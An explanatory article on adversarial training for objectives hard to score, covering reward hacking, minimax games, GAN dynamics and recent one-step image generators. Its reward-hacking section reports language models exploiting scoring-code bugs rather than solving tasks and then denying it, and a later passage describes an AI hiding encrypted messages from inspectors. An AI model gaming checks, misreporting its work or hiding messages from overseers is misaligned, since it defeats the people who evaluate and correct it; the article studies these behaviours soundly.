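# Adversarial and competitive training for objectives that are hard to specify

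## Goals that are easy to recognise and hard to score

In adversarial and competitive training, two or more machine learning systems train against each other with opposing goals. Engineers use these methods mostly for goals that people recognise on sight but cannot easily express as a number. The best-known examples are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator learns by trying to fool a detector of fake pictures, and the Go programs that became stronger than any human by playing against themselves. Researchers have since applied the idea to agents in simulated worlds, computer security and language models that argue with each other in front of a judge.

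### Objectives, proxies and reward hacking

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, an engineer has to supply an *objective*, a single number computed from what the model does. Training pushes this number down if it is a loss and up if it is a reward. The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would move the objective (these slopes make up the gradient), changes every parameter a little in the favourable direction, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the reward comes in response to the agent's actions, and training adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it.

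The designer's intentions influence training only through the score it optimises. Few goals can be measured directly, so designers use a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passed unit tests as a proxy for working code. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) attributes part of the difficulty to the limits of perception. A cleaning robot observes only what its camera shows, not the actual state of the office. If the designer therefore rewards it for seeing no mess, it can earn the full reward by blocking its camera.

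*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the designer wants. In one racing game, a boat sped in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the race. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a behaviour as hacking only if it raises the proxy while lowering the "true reward", a hypothetical score that the designers would be happy for a model to maximise.

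*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing it never lowers the true reward, and proves that such proxies hardly ever exist. If an agent may randomise freely among its actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same score. For example, suppose a clean kitchen is worth 2 points to the owner and a clean bedroom 1, while the proxy counts every clean room as 1. A robot that cleans the kitchen half the time and the bedroom never has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score of 1. If it instead cleans the kitchen 40 percent of the time and the bedroom 15 percent, the proxy rises to 0.55 and the true score falls to 0.95. The proxy is hackable even though both scores increase with more cleaning of either room. When the agent can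 choose only from a finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

Large language models still have this problem. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task, yet disavowed such tricks when asked about them. In one test, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts, and the rate stayed at 70 percent or higher with each of four added requests, including "please do not cheat". Cheating rates vary widely among newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In its November 2026 reports, the rate was 0.8 percent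 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

### Why some goals resist scoring

Anyone can tell in a second whether a generated photograph of a face looks realistic, but we have no formula for realism. Comparing the picture with a real photograph pixel by pixel works poorly, because a perfect picture's score drops sharply if the picture is shifted sideways by a few pixels, while a blurry average of many faces scores tolerably against all of them.

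For Go the formula is simple, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. But the score arrives only at the end of the game, often after more than two hundred moves, and doesn't show which moves mattered. A designer could ask experts to score individual moves, but that would again be a proxy, and experts can misjudge a good move. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that when the program played its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, but a score based on expert judgement would have marked it down.

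A third kind of goal is to prevent something from happening. A company wants its language model to refuse help with weapons however a user phrases the request, or to ignore hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Each failure is easy to recognise once it has happened, but nobody can list them all beforehand, because attackers also read the list and try things that aren't on it. Gray Swan runs public competitions to collect such attacks and has logged 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. In the round that ended on 27 November 2026, participants still broke all 24 models, succeeding in 0.3 percent of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant.

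### The counter-objective

Designers can respond by improving the proxy or by using many at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies that are all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, which should help against the quirks of any single measure. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already pointed out that some bad behaviours may affect all the measures in the same way. It also identified a deeper weakness in ordinary reward functions, which stay fixed while the agent keeps searching for gaps in them. It suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations that the first system rates highly and a human would rate low.

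A *counter-objective* is the objective of a second learner, set so that the second learner gains when the first one fails. When the task is to generate realistic photographs, the second learner is a detector that tries to tell real pictures from generated ones. The generator is scored on how well it fools the detector, so nobody has to define realism. In Go, the second learner is a copy of the program. Because the copy is equally strong, each side wins about half the games, and small improvements show up in the score. A beginner who plays only masters loses every game and learns almost nothing from the results. When the task is to resist attacks, the second learner is an attacking model that is rewarded for each success. As the defender learns to stop one trick, the attacker has to find another to keep earning rewards, so the list of known failures grows during training instead of being set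 in advance.

### What it means to play well

A score against an opponent depends on who the opponent is, so "doing well" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the opponent. Game theory provides one, which can be illustrated with rock-paper-scissors. In this example, the winner of each round takes one point from the loser, and a draw scores nothing. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum game*.

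Suppose a player has a weakness for rock and chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Opponent always plays | Player wins | Draw | Player loses | Player's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Paper | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Scissors | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given fixed opponent. Against this player, it is to play paper every round, which wins an average of 0.3 points a round. Mixing in rock or scissors would lower that average.

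A cautious player looks for the strategy with the best worst case, and the result it guarantees is the *minimax value* of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a player who had to announce a single move in advance would lose every round, while one who heard the opponent's move first would win every round, a gap of two points. The gap disappears if players may randomise, because a player can announce that they will choose each move with probability one third, and every reply to that averages zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with randomisation, the highest average score one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit them in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) builds on this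 theorem. When both players choose each move with probability one third, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies with that property is a *Nash equilibrium*.

The distance from this ideal has a measure too. The *exploitability* of a strategy is what a best-responding opponent wins against it, minus what that opponent would get at equilibrium; *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes it as

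exploitability of σ₁ = b₂(σ₁) − v₂*

where b₂(σ₁) is the second player's best-response payoff against the strategy σ₁ and v₂* is the second player's payoff at equilibrium. For the player who favours rock this comes to 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. "Always paper", the strategy that beats this player, loses a full point a round to scissors and so has an exploitability of 1. Winning a match and being hard to beat are different things.

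Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a small version of poker. Best-responding opponents won a total of 4.78 from the agent over the two seats at the table. They won 4.74 from a player that acted at random, so by this measure training had not improved the agent.

Exploitability has limits as a measure. Computing it exactly requires searching the whole tree of possible play, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly 10^170 decision points. It is also coarse in games that end in a plain win or loss, since a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is formally as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore freeze the policy under test and train a new opponent against it. Freezing one side turns the game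 into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the amount of training the opponent needs gives some indication of how hard the flaw was to find. Any weakness the opponent finds is real, but the result is only a lower bound on exploitability because an opponent that learns badly may miss weaknesses.

### Why training can miss an equilibrium

Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that two learners who improve step by step will reach it. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player keeps switching to the best response to the other's last strategy, the players cycle through rock, paper and scissors without end.

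Gradient steps can fail even in a game without such an obvious cycle. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise f(x,y) = xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = 0, y = 0, where neither player can change f by moving alone. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives this game by reducing a GAN to one parameter for each player.

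The slope of xy in the x direction is y, and in the y direction it is x. With steps of size 0.1, taken by both players at the same moment, the updates are

new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x

If the players start at (1, 0), their next points are (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2), so they have begun to travel around the solution instead of towards it. Each move, (−0.1y, 0.1x), is at a right angle to the line from the current point to the solution, so by Pythagoras the squared distance to the solution grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. After 100 steps, the players have gone around the solution about one and a half times. The squared distance has grown by a factor of 1.01^100, about 2.70, so they are about 1.64 times as far from the solution as when they began. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021)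 notes that simultaneous steps diverge in games of this type at any step size.

If the players instead take turns, so that y responds to x's latest move, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays exactly constant. From the same start, the players follow a near-circle around the solution without converging or diverging, and complete a lap roughly every 63 steps. Their distance from the solution stays within about 3 percent of its starting value.

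One remedy is to average all the points visited. Gidel and colleagues show that this average converges to the solution if the players alternate, but not if they move simultaneously. Another remedy is for each player to look ahead by working out where a normal step would lead, taking the slope there, and applying it from the original position. In the xy game this shrinks the distance to the solution to about 0.61 of its starting value over 100 steps. For games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which strategies are probabilities and the equilibrium uses every move, Nan and colleagues proved that the average under alternating steps converges to equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of steps. With simultaneous steps the rate appears to be only 1/√T. Training for four times as many steps cuts the bound on the error to a quarter at the 1/T rate, but only to a half at the 1/√T rate.

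These guarantees depend on the games having a simple shape. The losses of a real GAN are not convex (roughly, they have many separate valleys), and Gidel and colleagues point out that an equilibrium in fixed parameter settings may then not exist. Progress is also harder to measure. In ordinary training a falling loss is a sign of progress, but when two learners compete, a steady 50 percent win rate could mean that both are improving, both are going in circles, or both have stopped learning.

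### Whether a second learner only moves the problem

The main objection to this approach is that it moves the specification problem without solving it. A designer who cannot define misbehaviour trains a second model to catch the first one misbehaving. But the second model also needs an objective, and if that objective refers to misbehaviour, the designer still has to define it.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a question-answering system that trains by trying to convince a second system that it is human. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the first will learn to be grammatical, but training will not reward it for being correct. The second system may also rely on the wrong cue. They repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to recognise kinds of bugs on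 microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, which left air bubbles of different sizes. It had learned to recognise the bubbles, so a generator trained against it would learn to draw bubbles.

Training against a second learner replaces the goal that is hard to define with a question that may be easier to check. A detector of fake pictures, for example, has to guess whether a picture came from a collection of photographs or from the generator. The training program can check the guess because it fetched the picture. The photographs show what realistic pictures look like, so nobody has to define realism. In Go, the rules determine who won. In a security exercise, a program can check whether a planted password left the system. The original difficulty remains in full only where no such question is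 available and the second learner's objective has to include the notion that the designer could not define.

Much then depends on whether checking is easier than doing, and sometimes it is not. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system that writes novels can plagiarise one and disguise the copy more easily than a reader can find the original. They also describe a system that draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the least significant digits of the pixel values. Those digits would look random even without a message, so an inspector without the key has no effective way to tell which pictures contain one, even if the inspector is more intelligent than the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that, in its own proposal, the checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. The cat example suggests why that qualification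 is needed, since a more intelligent inspector could still miss the message.

The key thing to identify in each case is the *external check*, which is whatever outside the two learners decides who won a round. It may be a collection of real data, the rules of a game, a program, or a human or model acting as judge. Without one, two learners can draw with each other at any level of play, even a very poor one. The check gives them an outside standard, but they can exploit any gap between it and the designer's goal, as with any other proxy. One simulated claw, trained on human judgements, learned to hover in front of a ball so that the person watching thought it had taken hold. Programs that check other programs also have gaps, and Rogero expects that future work on code may be limited less by writing solutions than by verifying them, as coding agents outgrow the tests that are supposed to catch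 them out.

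## Image generators trained against a detector of fakes

Before adversarial training, engineers usually trained image-producing networks to minimize squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the output's pixels and those of a target photograph. Suppose a pixel near the edge of a building is equally likely, given the network's input, to be black (0) or white (1). Outputting either extreme gives an average squared error of 0.5, while outputting a mid-grey of 0.5 gives only 0.25. Training therefore pushes the network to output grey where the input leaves the shade uncertain, and a row of grey pixels along an edge looks like blur.

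Absolute error (L1) has a similar flaw, because the guess that minimises it is the median. Suppose green is −1, grey is 0 and red is 1, and a bus is green with probability 0.4, grey with probability 0.2 and red with probability 0.4. Guessing grey gives an average error of 0.8, while guessing red or green gives 1, so the network outputs grey, the least likely of the three colours.

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, describe pix2pix, a system that turns one kind of picture into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. They consider designing losses that force sharp, realistic output an open problem that generally requires expert knowledge. They instead state only a high-level goal, "make the output indistinguishable from reality", and learn the loss by training a detector of fakes alongside the generator. Blurry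 pictures look obviously fake, so the detector learns to penalise blur.

Isola and colleagues showed people a real and a generated aerial photograph for one second each and asked which was fake. The generated picture fooled people in 18.9 percent of trials when pix2pix had trained on both the detector and L1, and in 0.8 percent when it had trained on L1 alone. Perfect forgeries would fool people half the time. The benefit of the detector depended on the task. For the reverse translation, from photograph to map, the rates were 6.1 and 2.8 percent, a difference that could be chance. When labeling every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on, pix2pix got 86 percent of pixels right with L1 alone and 74 percent with the detector alone. Isola and colleagues suggest that simple losses are mostly enough for that task because its goal is less ambiguous.

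The experiments also show that a detector penalises only flaws it can detect from its input. In one variant, the detector received the generated street scene but not the label map that the generator had started from. The generator then produced nearly the same picture for every input, since any convincing street would pass. A detector that classified one pixel at a time improved the colours, turning a bus from grey to red, but did not make the pictures sharper. Classifying patches of 16 by 16 pixels gave sharp pictures with a visible tiling pattern at larger scales. The final system used patches of 70 by 70 pixels and kept the L1 loss, with a weight of 100, because the detector alone introduced artefacts in some applications.

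### The game between generator and discriminator

The detector in pix2pix comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In their design the *generator* G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z). The *discriminator* D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. The two networks play a zero-sum game over a single quantity:

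V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

Training changes the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. A discriminator that gives 1 to every real sample and 0 to every fake reaches the maximum, which is zero. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of real samples, and generate a batch of fakes from fresh random numbers.
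2. Move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises V on these samples.
3. Generate a new batch of fakes, and move the generator's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers V.

The discriminator can take several training steps for each step of the generator, though Goodfellow and colleagues used one. Fully training the discriminator in every round would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would overfit by memorising the examples. The generator receives no real pictures. It can still learn because the discriminator is also a network, so the training program can calculate how changing each pixel would alter the discriminator's output, and then how changing each of the generator's parameters would alter those pixels.

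This signal is weak early in training, when the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The discriminator computes D, the probability that an image is real, by squashing an unbounded score, or logit, into the range from 0 to 1. When D is near 0, log(1 − D) barely changes with the logit. At D = 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the logit is −0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D). The slope of log D at the same point is 0.99, so the signal is 99 times as strong and pushes in the same direction. Pix2pix also uses this *non-saturating loss*.

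### What the best discriminator measures

Freeze the generator and consider one possible sample x. Let p(x) be its probability in the real data and q(x) its probability under the generator. The discriminator's output y for this sample contributes

p(x) log y + q(x) log(1 − y)

to V. The slope of this expression in y is p(x)/y − q(x)/(1 − y), which is zero when

y = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

So for each x, the best discriminator outputs the fraction of its occurrences, real and generated combined, that are real. If the generator matches the data exactly, this fraction is 1/2 everywhere, and V equals log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.386.

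Putting the best discriminator back into V gives

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q)

where JSD is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, average p and q into a mixture m, take the average of log(p/m) over samples from p and the average of log(q/m) over samples from q, and halve the sum. It is zero only when the distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693. A generator playing against a perfect discriminator is therefore minimising a definite distance to the real data, although nobody has written that distance into the program.

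In a simple example, there are only two possible pictures, A and B. The real data are 80% A and 20% B, and the generator produces each half the time.

| Picture | Real data | Generator | Best discriminator's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.615 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.286 |

Then V = 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714, which is about −1.285. That is 0.101 above the minimum of −1.386, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.051. The generator can lower V by raising its probability of producing A from 0.5 to 0.8.

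Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the generator's distribution converges to the real one, but only under idealised conditions. Both networks must have enough capacity, the discriminator must reach its best response at every step, and each update must adjust the generated probabilities directly. Real training satisfies none of these conditions exactly. It adjusts a network's parameters rather than the probabilities themselves, and a small change in one parameter can shift the probabilities of many pictures at once. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged the lack of guarantees and relied on such networks performing very well in practice.

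### How the training goes wrong

The best-known failure is *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs because they are enough to beat the current discriminator. A mode is a cluster of similar samples, such as one kind of face. Mode collapse can happen even in the two-picture world. If the discriminator stays fixed at 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B while the generator keeps training, the generator's best response is to produce A every time, because A is more convincing. It then matches the data less well than before, with a divergence of about 0.075. Once the discriminator adapts, it gives A 0.444 and B 1, because B now appears only in real data, and the generator's best response is to produce only B. This cycle can continue indefinitely. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of mode collapse in the original work, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and advised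 against training the generator too far without updating the discriminator.

Training the discriminator further can also deprive the generator of a useful gradient. Photographs fill only a thin sliver of the space of all possible pixel grids, and a generator's outputs fill another. The two hardly overlap, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this discriminator's slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives the generator no direction for improvement. They also froze a partly trained generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. As *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) reports, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. The designer therefore has to train the discriminator enough to give accurate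 feedback, but not so much that the gradient vanishes. The non-saturating loss avoids the vanishing gradient, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that it makes the generator's updates highly unstable.

Even with a usable gradient, the players may circle the solution without reaching it, as in the xy game that Gidel and colleagues derived from a GAN. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) explain the mechanism in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, using almost the same game. All the real data sit at 0, the generator produces a single point, and the discriminator is a straight line through 0 with an adjustable slope. When the generator's point is to the right of 0, the discriminator tilts to give higher scores to points further left, which moves the generator's point towards 0. The line keeps tilting until the point arrives, so its slope is steepest when the fakes are perfect.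 Nothing in the game flattens the line at that moment, so the slope carries the point past 0 to the other side.

Other researchers had proved that GANs converge near the solution if both the data and the generated samples spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues showed that this condition is necessary to the proof. Their single-point example violates the condition, and photographs probably do too.

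### Changing the loss

The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives poor guidance when two distributions don't overlap. If the real data sit at 0 and the generator's output at θ, the divergence is log 2 whether θ is 0.01 or 100, so it doesn't reflect how far the output is from the data. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced it with the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth. *Recognition and Synthesis of Object Transport Motion* (2020) plots both measures for a shift of this kind. The divergence jumps to log 2 as soon as θ leaves zero, while the Wasserstein distance equals the absolute value of θ, so its slope shows which way to move the output.

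Nobody can compute this distance directly for the full distribution of photographs, but it has an equivalent form that a second network can estimate:

Wasserstein distance = the largest possible value of (average score of real samples − average score of generated samples)

The maximum is over all scoring functions whose slope never exceeds 1. The discriminator becomes a *critic* that gives each sample an unbounded score instead of a probability, and *Wasserstein GAN* limits the size of the critic's weights to bound its slope. Training the critic further makes its gradient more reliable, so the designer no longer has to limit its training. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou also argue that training the critic to its optimum rules out mode collapse, because collapse is the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator.

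In practice the critic takes a fixed number of steps per round and never reaches the optimum. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a Wasserstein GAN trained this way generally fails to converge on their single-point example. The ideal critic's slope flips from −1 to 1 when the generator's point crosses zero, and a critic that learns in small steps always makes this change too late. WGAN-GP, a popular variant that pulls the critic's slope towards 1, also failed to converge on this example, even though it had worked well on real images.

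Mescheder and colleagues instead penalise the critic for having any slope at the real data. Their penalty, R1, is

R1 = (γ/2) × average over real x of (slope of D at x)²

where γ sets its strength. If the generator is already perfect, a tilted critic now pays a price and gains nothing, so it flattens out. In the xy game, with steps of 0.1 and γ = 1, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one that brings the players to less than 1 percent of their starting distance after 100 steps. For general GANs they proved convergence at small step sizes, provided that training starts sufficiently close to the solution, that the generator is able to reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small deviation. They did not prove that training gets close in the first place. On pictures from all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, training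 without a penalty soon ended in mode collapse, while training with R1 was stable.

Mode collapse has another cause, which a flatter critic does not remove. An ordinary discriminator needs only one boundary between real and fake, and a generator can satisfy it by moving all its samples just across that boundary at any convenient place. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, address both problems with a system named R3GAN. Its loss is *relativistic*, which means that the critic scores each fake against a real sample:

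L = average of f(D(fake) − D(real)), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The generator lowers L and the critic raises it. Each fake now has to look as real as the photograph it is paired with, which in effect puts a boundary near every real sample, so the generator no longer benefits from ignoring part of the data. According to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima, where training can settle with part of the data missing, and the relativistic loss has none. A downward path to the best solution therefore exists, but gradient steps may not follow it. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge, but that adding R1, or the matching penalty R2 on generated samples, makes it converge if it starts near the solution.

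Their experiment shows that training can fail even when theory guarantees convergence near the solution. They trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 1,000 modes. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss, at every penalty strength from 0.1 to 100, although the theoretical guarantee holds for R1 alone. The networks start far from the solution, and a penalty on real data does little to restrain the critic's behaviour on fakes. With both penalties, training was stable, and the relativistic loss recovered all 1,000 modes, compared with 693 for the ordinary loss. No theorem yet guarantees that a GAN will reach the solution from an arbitrary start, so designers still have to find out by experiment.

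### Where GANs stand

Comparing image generators requires a score, which brings back the problem that GANs were meant to avoid. The usual choice is the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID. A fixed image classifier, Inception, converts every picture into a list of numerical features. The program computes the mean and the covariance (how the features vary together) for a large set of real pictures and for a large set of generated ones, and then measures the distance between the two results:

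FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ stands for a mean and Σ for a covariance matrix, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that feature, and generated ones have 1 and 2, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better, and a generator that produces only a few kinds of picture scores badly because its features vary too little.

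FID is still a proxy for image quality. It compares only the means and covariances of the features, and it depends on which features the classifier learned. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) attaches a warning to the score of a competing model, StyleGAN-XL, because it used a discriminator pre-trained on ImageNet, and such discriminators lower FID by more than they improve the images.

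GAT, first released in September 2025, uses transformers, the architecture behind large language models, for both the generator and the detector, and trains them with an approximate version of R3GAN's loss. Enlarging the networks without changing the settings often made training diverge, so GAT lowers the learning rate in proportion to the networks' width. It reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, a record at the time for models that generate a picture in a single pass through the network.

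In May 2026, W-Flow, a method without a discriminator, did much better. Its largest version scored 1.29 (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*).

| One-step generator | Trained against a discriminator | Parameters (millions) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | Yes | 112 | 6.95 |
| GigaGAN | Yes | 569 | 3.45 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Yes | 166 | 2.30 |
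| GAT, largest | Yes | 602 | 2.18 |
| Drifting Model, large | No | 463 | 1.54 |
| W-Flow, base | No | 133 | 1.52 |
| W-Flow, largest | No | 679 | 1.29 |

W-Flow has much the same goal as a Wasserstein GAN but computes the difference between generated and real pictures directly instead of training an opponent to estimate it. At each step it takes a batch of each and finds the plan that turns the generated batch into the real one with the least total change. This plan gives each generated picture a direction in which to move. The program subtracts a similar term, computed between two generated batches, to keep the pictures from bunching together. The generator then learns to produce the slightly improved pictures. Han and colleagues chose this method partly because of the "well-known instability" of adversarial training.

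Differences in training length may explain part of the gap. GAT trained for 60 passes through the dataset, while the second-largest W-Flow trained for 1,280 to reach 1.35. But that W-Flow model had already reached 1.55 after 384 passes, and the base version beat GAT with less than a quarter as many parameters. W-Flow still relies on a learned network, since it compares pictures using the features of a pre-trained one. But that network and the rule for measuring distance both stay fixed, so the designer does not have to balance two learners. Training against an opponent no longer gives the best results for generating ImageNet pictures in one step.

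### A single adversarial loss for a text-to-image model

Adversarial losses are still common in training faster image generators. Most current generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. The results are good but slow to produce, so engineers use *distillation*, in which a student network learns from the diffusion model, its teacher, to produce an image in one step or a few. Training the student with squared error again tends to produce blurry images, so many methods add a detector of fakes. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) lists several such students of the text-to-image model SDXL, all of which combine the adversarial loss with another kind of training. For example, SDXL-Turbo adds a loss based on the teacher's denoising predictions, and SDXL-Lightning first learns to imitate the teacher's step-by-step path, then goes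 through four adversarial stages.

ROAD, which appeared in October 2026, uses the adversarial loss alone. The student starts as a copy of the diffusion model and never consults it again. It turns noise and a text prompt into a picture in one step, and a critic compares the results with 500,000 real captioned images. The critic has three parts:

- A frozen, pre-trained vision network, DINOv3, converts each picture into features.
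- A random *mixing* recombines these features, so that the critic can't rely on a few dominant ones.
- Small trainable networks, known as heads, read the mixed features together with the words of the prompt and give a separate score for each region of the picture.

Earlier critics of this type averaged the regional scores before applying R1. The slopes of different regions' scores can then cancel, so the penalty can be small even when each slope is steep. ROAD penalises the slope of each score separately.

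ROAD's one-step version of SDXL reached an FID of 11.03 on 10,000 prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The original model scored 19.29, and the best other one-step student that Li and colleagues tested scored 15.23. With a second teacher, SD3.5-M, ROAD scored 13.73, while the original scored 18.01 at 40 steps. These figures are not comparable with the ImageNet scores above, because the reference pictures and the task are different. Li and colleagues also measured FID every 500 steps and kept the lowest score from each training run. A student can beat its teacher on this measure because it trains directly against real photographs. On scores that predict which picture people would prefer, ROAD ranked near the middle of the SDXL students, and its SD3.5-M version scored below most of its four-step competitors.

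### A generator and a critic that adapted to each other

Earlier designs choose the random mixing once and keep it fixed throughout training. When Li and colleagues did the same, image quality improved quickly, then began to fluctuate and slowly got worse. They tried the standard remedies for a discriminator that has memorised its training data, which randomly alter the images before they reach the discriminator. These barely helped, lowering the best FID from 14.54 to 14.46 and 14.38.

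Meanwhile the critic seemed to be working well. Li and colleagues tracked its *margin*, the average score it gives real pictures minus the average it gives generated ones. The margin stayed large and almost constant while FID deteriorated. To test whether the margin depended on the mixing used in training, they took saved copies of the system from every 5,000 steps between 5,000 and 30,000 and changed only the mixing. Under the training mixing, the margin was between 5.1 and 5.3 at the first five points and 4.5 at the last. Under eight freshly drawn mixings it was about 0 every time, which means the critic could not tell real pictures from generated ones.

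This result alone is less damning than it sounds, because the heads had only ever received features mixed in one way, and even a critic that judged realism very well might fail on scrambled inputs. In a second test, which bears more directly on the pictures, Li and colleagues trained new, simple classifiers to separate real from generated pictures, some using the training mixing and some using fresh ones. From about 2,500 steps onwards, the classifiers did worse with the training mixing, especially on features from the shallower layers of the vision network. The generator's remaining flaws were therefore harder to detect under the mixing its critic had used than under fresh ones.

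Their explanation starts from the fact that a random mixing amplifies some combinations of features and shrinks others. In a simplified linear model, they prove that training corrects an error at a rate equal to the square of its amplification. An error that the mixing passes on at a tenth of the usual strength therefore takes a hundred times as long to fix, and about 12 percent of directions in the part of the mixing that matters most are weakened at least that much. Training removes the more visible errors early but leaves the faint ones. On this account, the generator and critic then keep adapting to each other around the same fixed view until quality suffers.

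The remedy is to draw a new mixing every 5,000 steps and keep everything else. The margin drops towards zero after each change and recovers as the heads adjust. This lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08 and largely prevented the late decline, and the separate slope penalties brought it down to 11.03. Redrawing every 2,000 or 10,000 steps worked about as well. The linear model shows why faint errors persist, but Li and colleagues present mutual adaptation as an interpretation supported by several pieces of evidence, none of which is conclusive alone. The improvement after redrawing is the strongest evidence, although a regular disturbance might help training for other reasons.

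Real photographs provided a sound external check in every round, and the critic kept classifying the pictures correctly. But a critic can separate real from fake by cues that are peculiar to its own view of the pictures, as the classifier in Dietterich's laboratory recognised insects by their air bubbles. The generator receives corrections only for what that view shows clearly, so the critic's confidence is weak evidence that the pictures are improving. A better test is to freeze the generator and train a new judge against it with a different view of the pictures, much as Timbers and colleagues froze a game-playing policy and trained a new opponent to find its weaknesses.

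Giving the critic a more capable vision network does not necessarily improve the results. Li and colleagues tried three sizes of DINOv3 with the refreshed mixing, and the middle one gave the best FID, 12.08, against 15.14 for the smallest and 16.33 for the largest. They attribute this to an imbalance between the generator and the critic, which their method reduces but does not eliminate.

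## Imitating an expert whose reward is unknown

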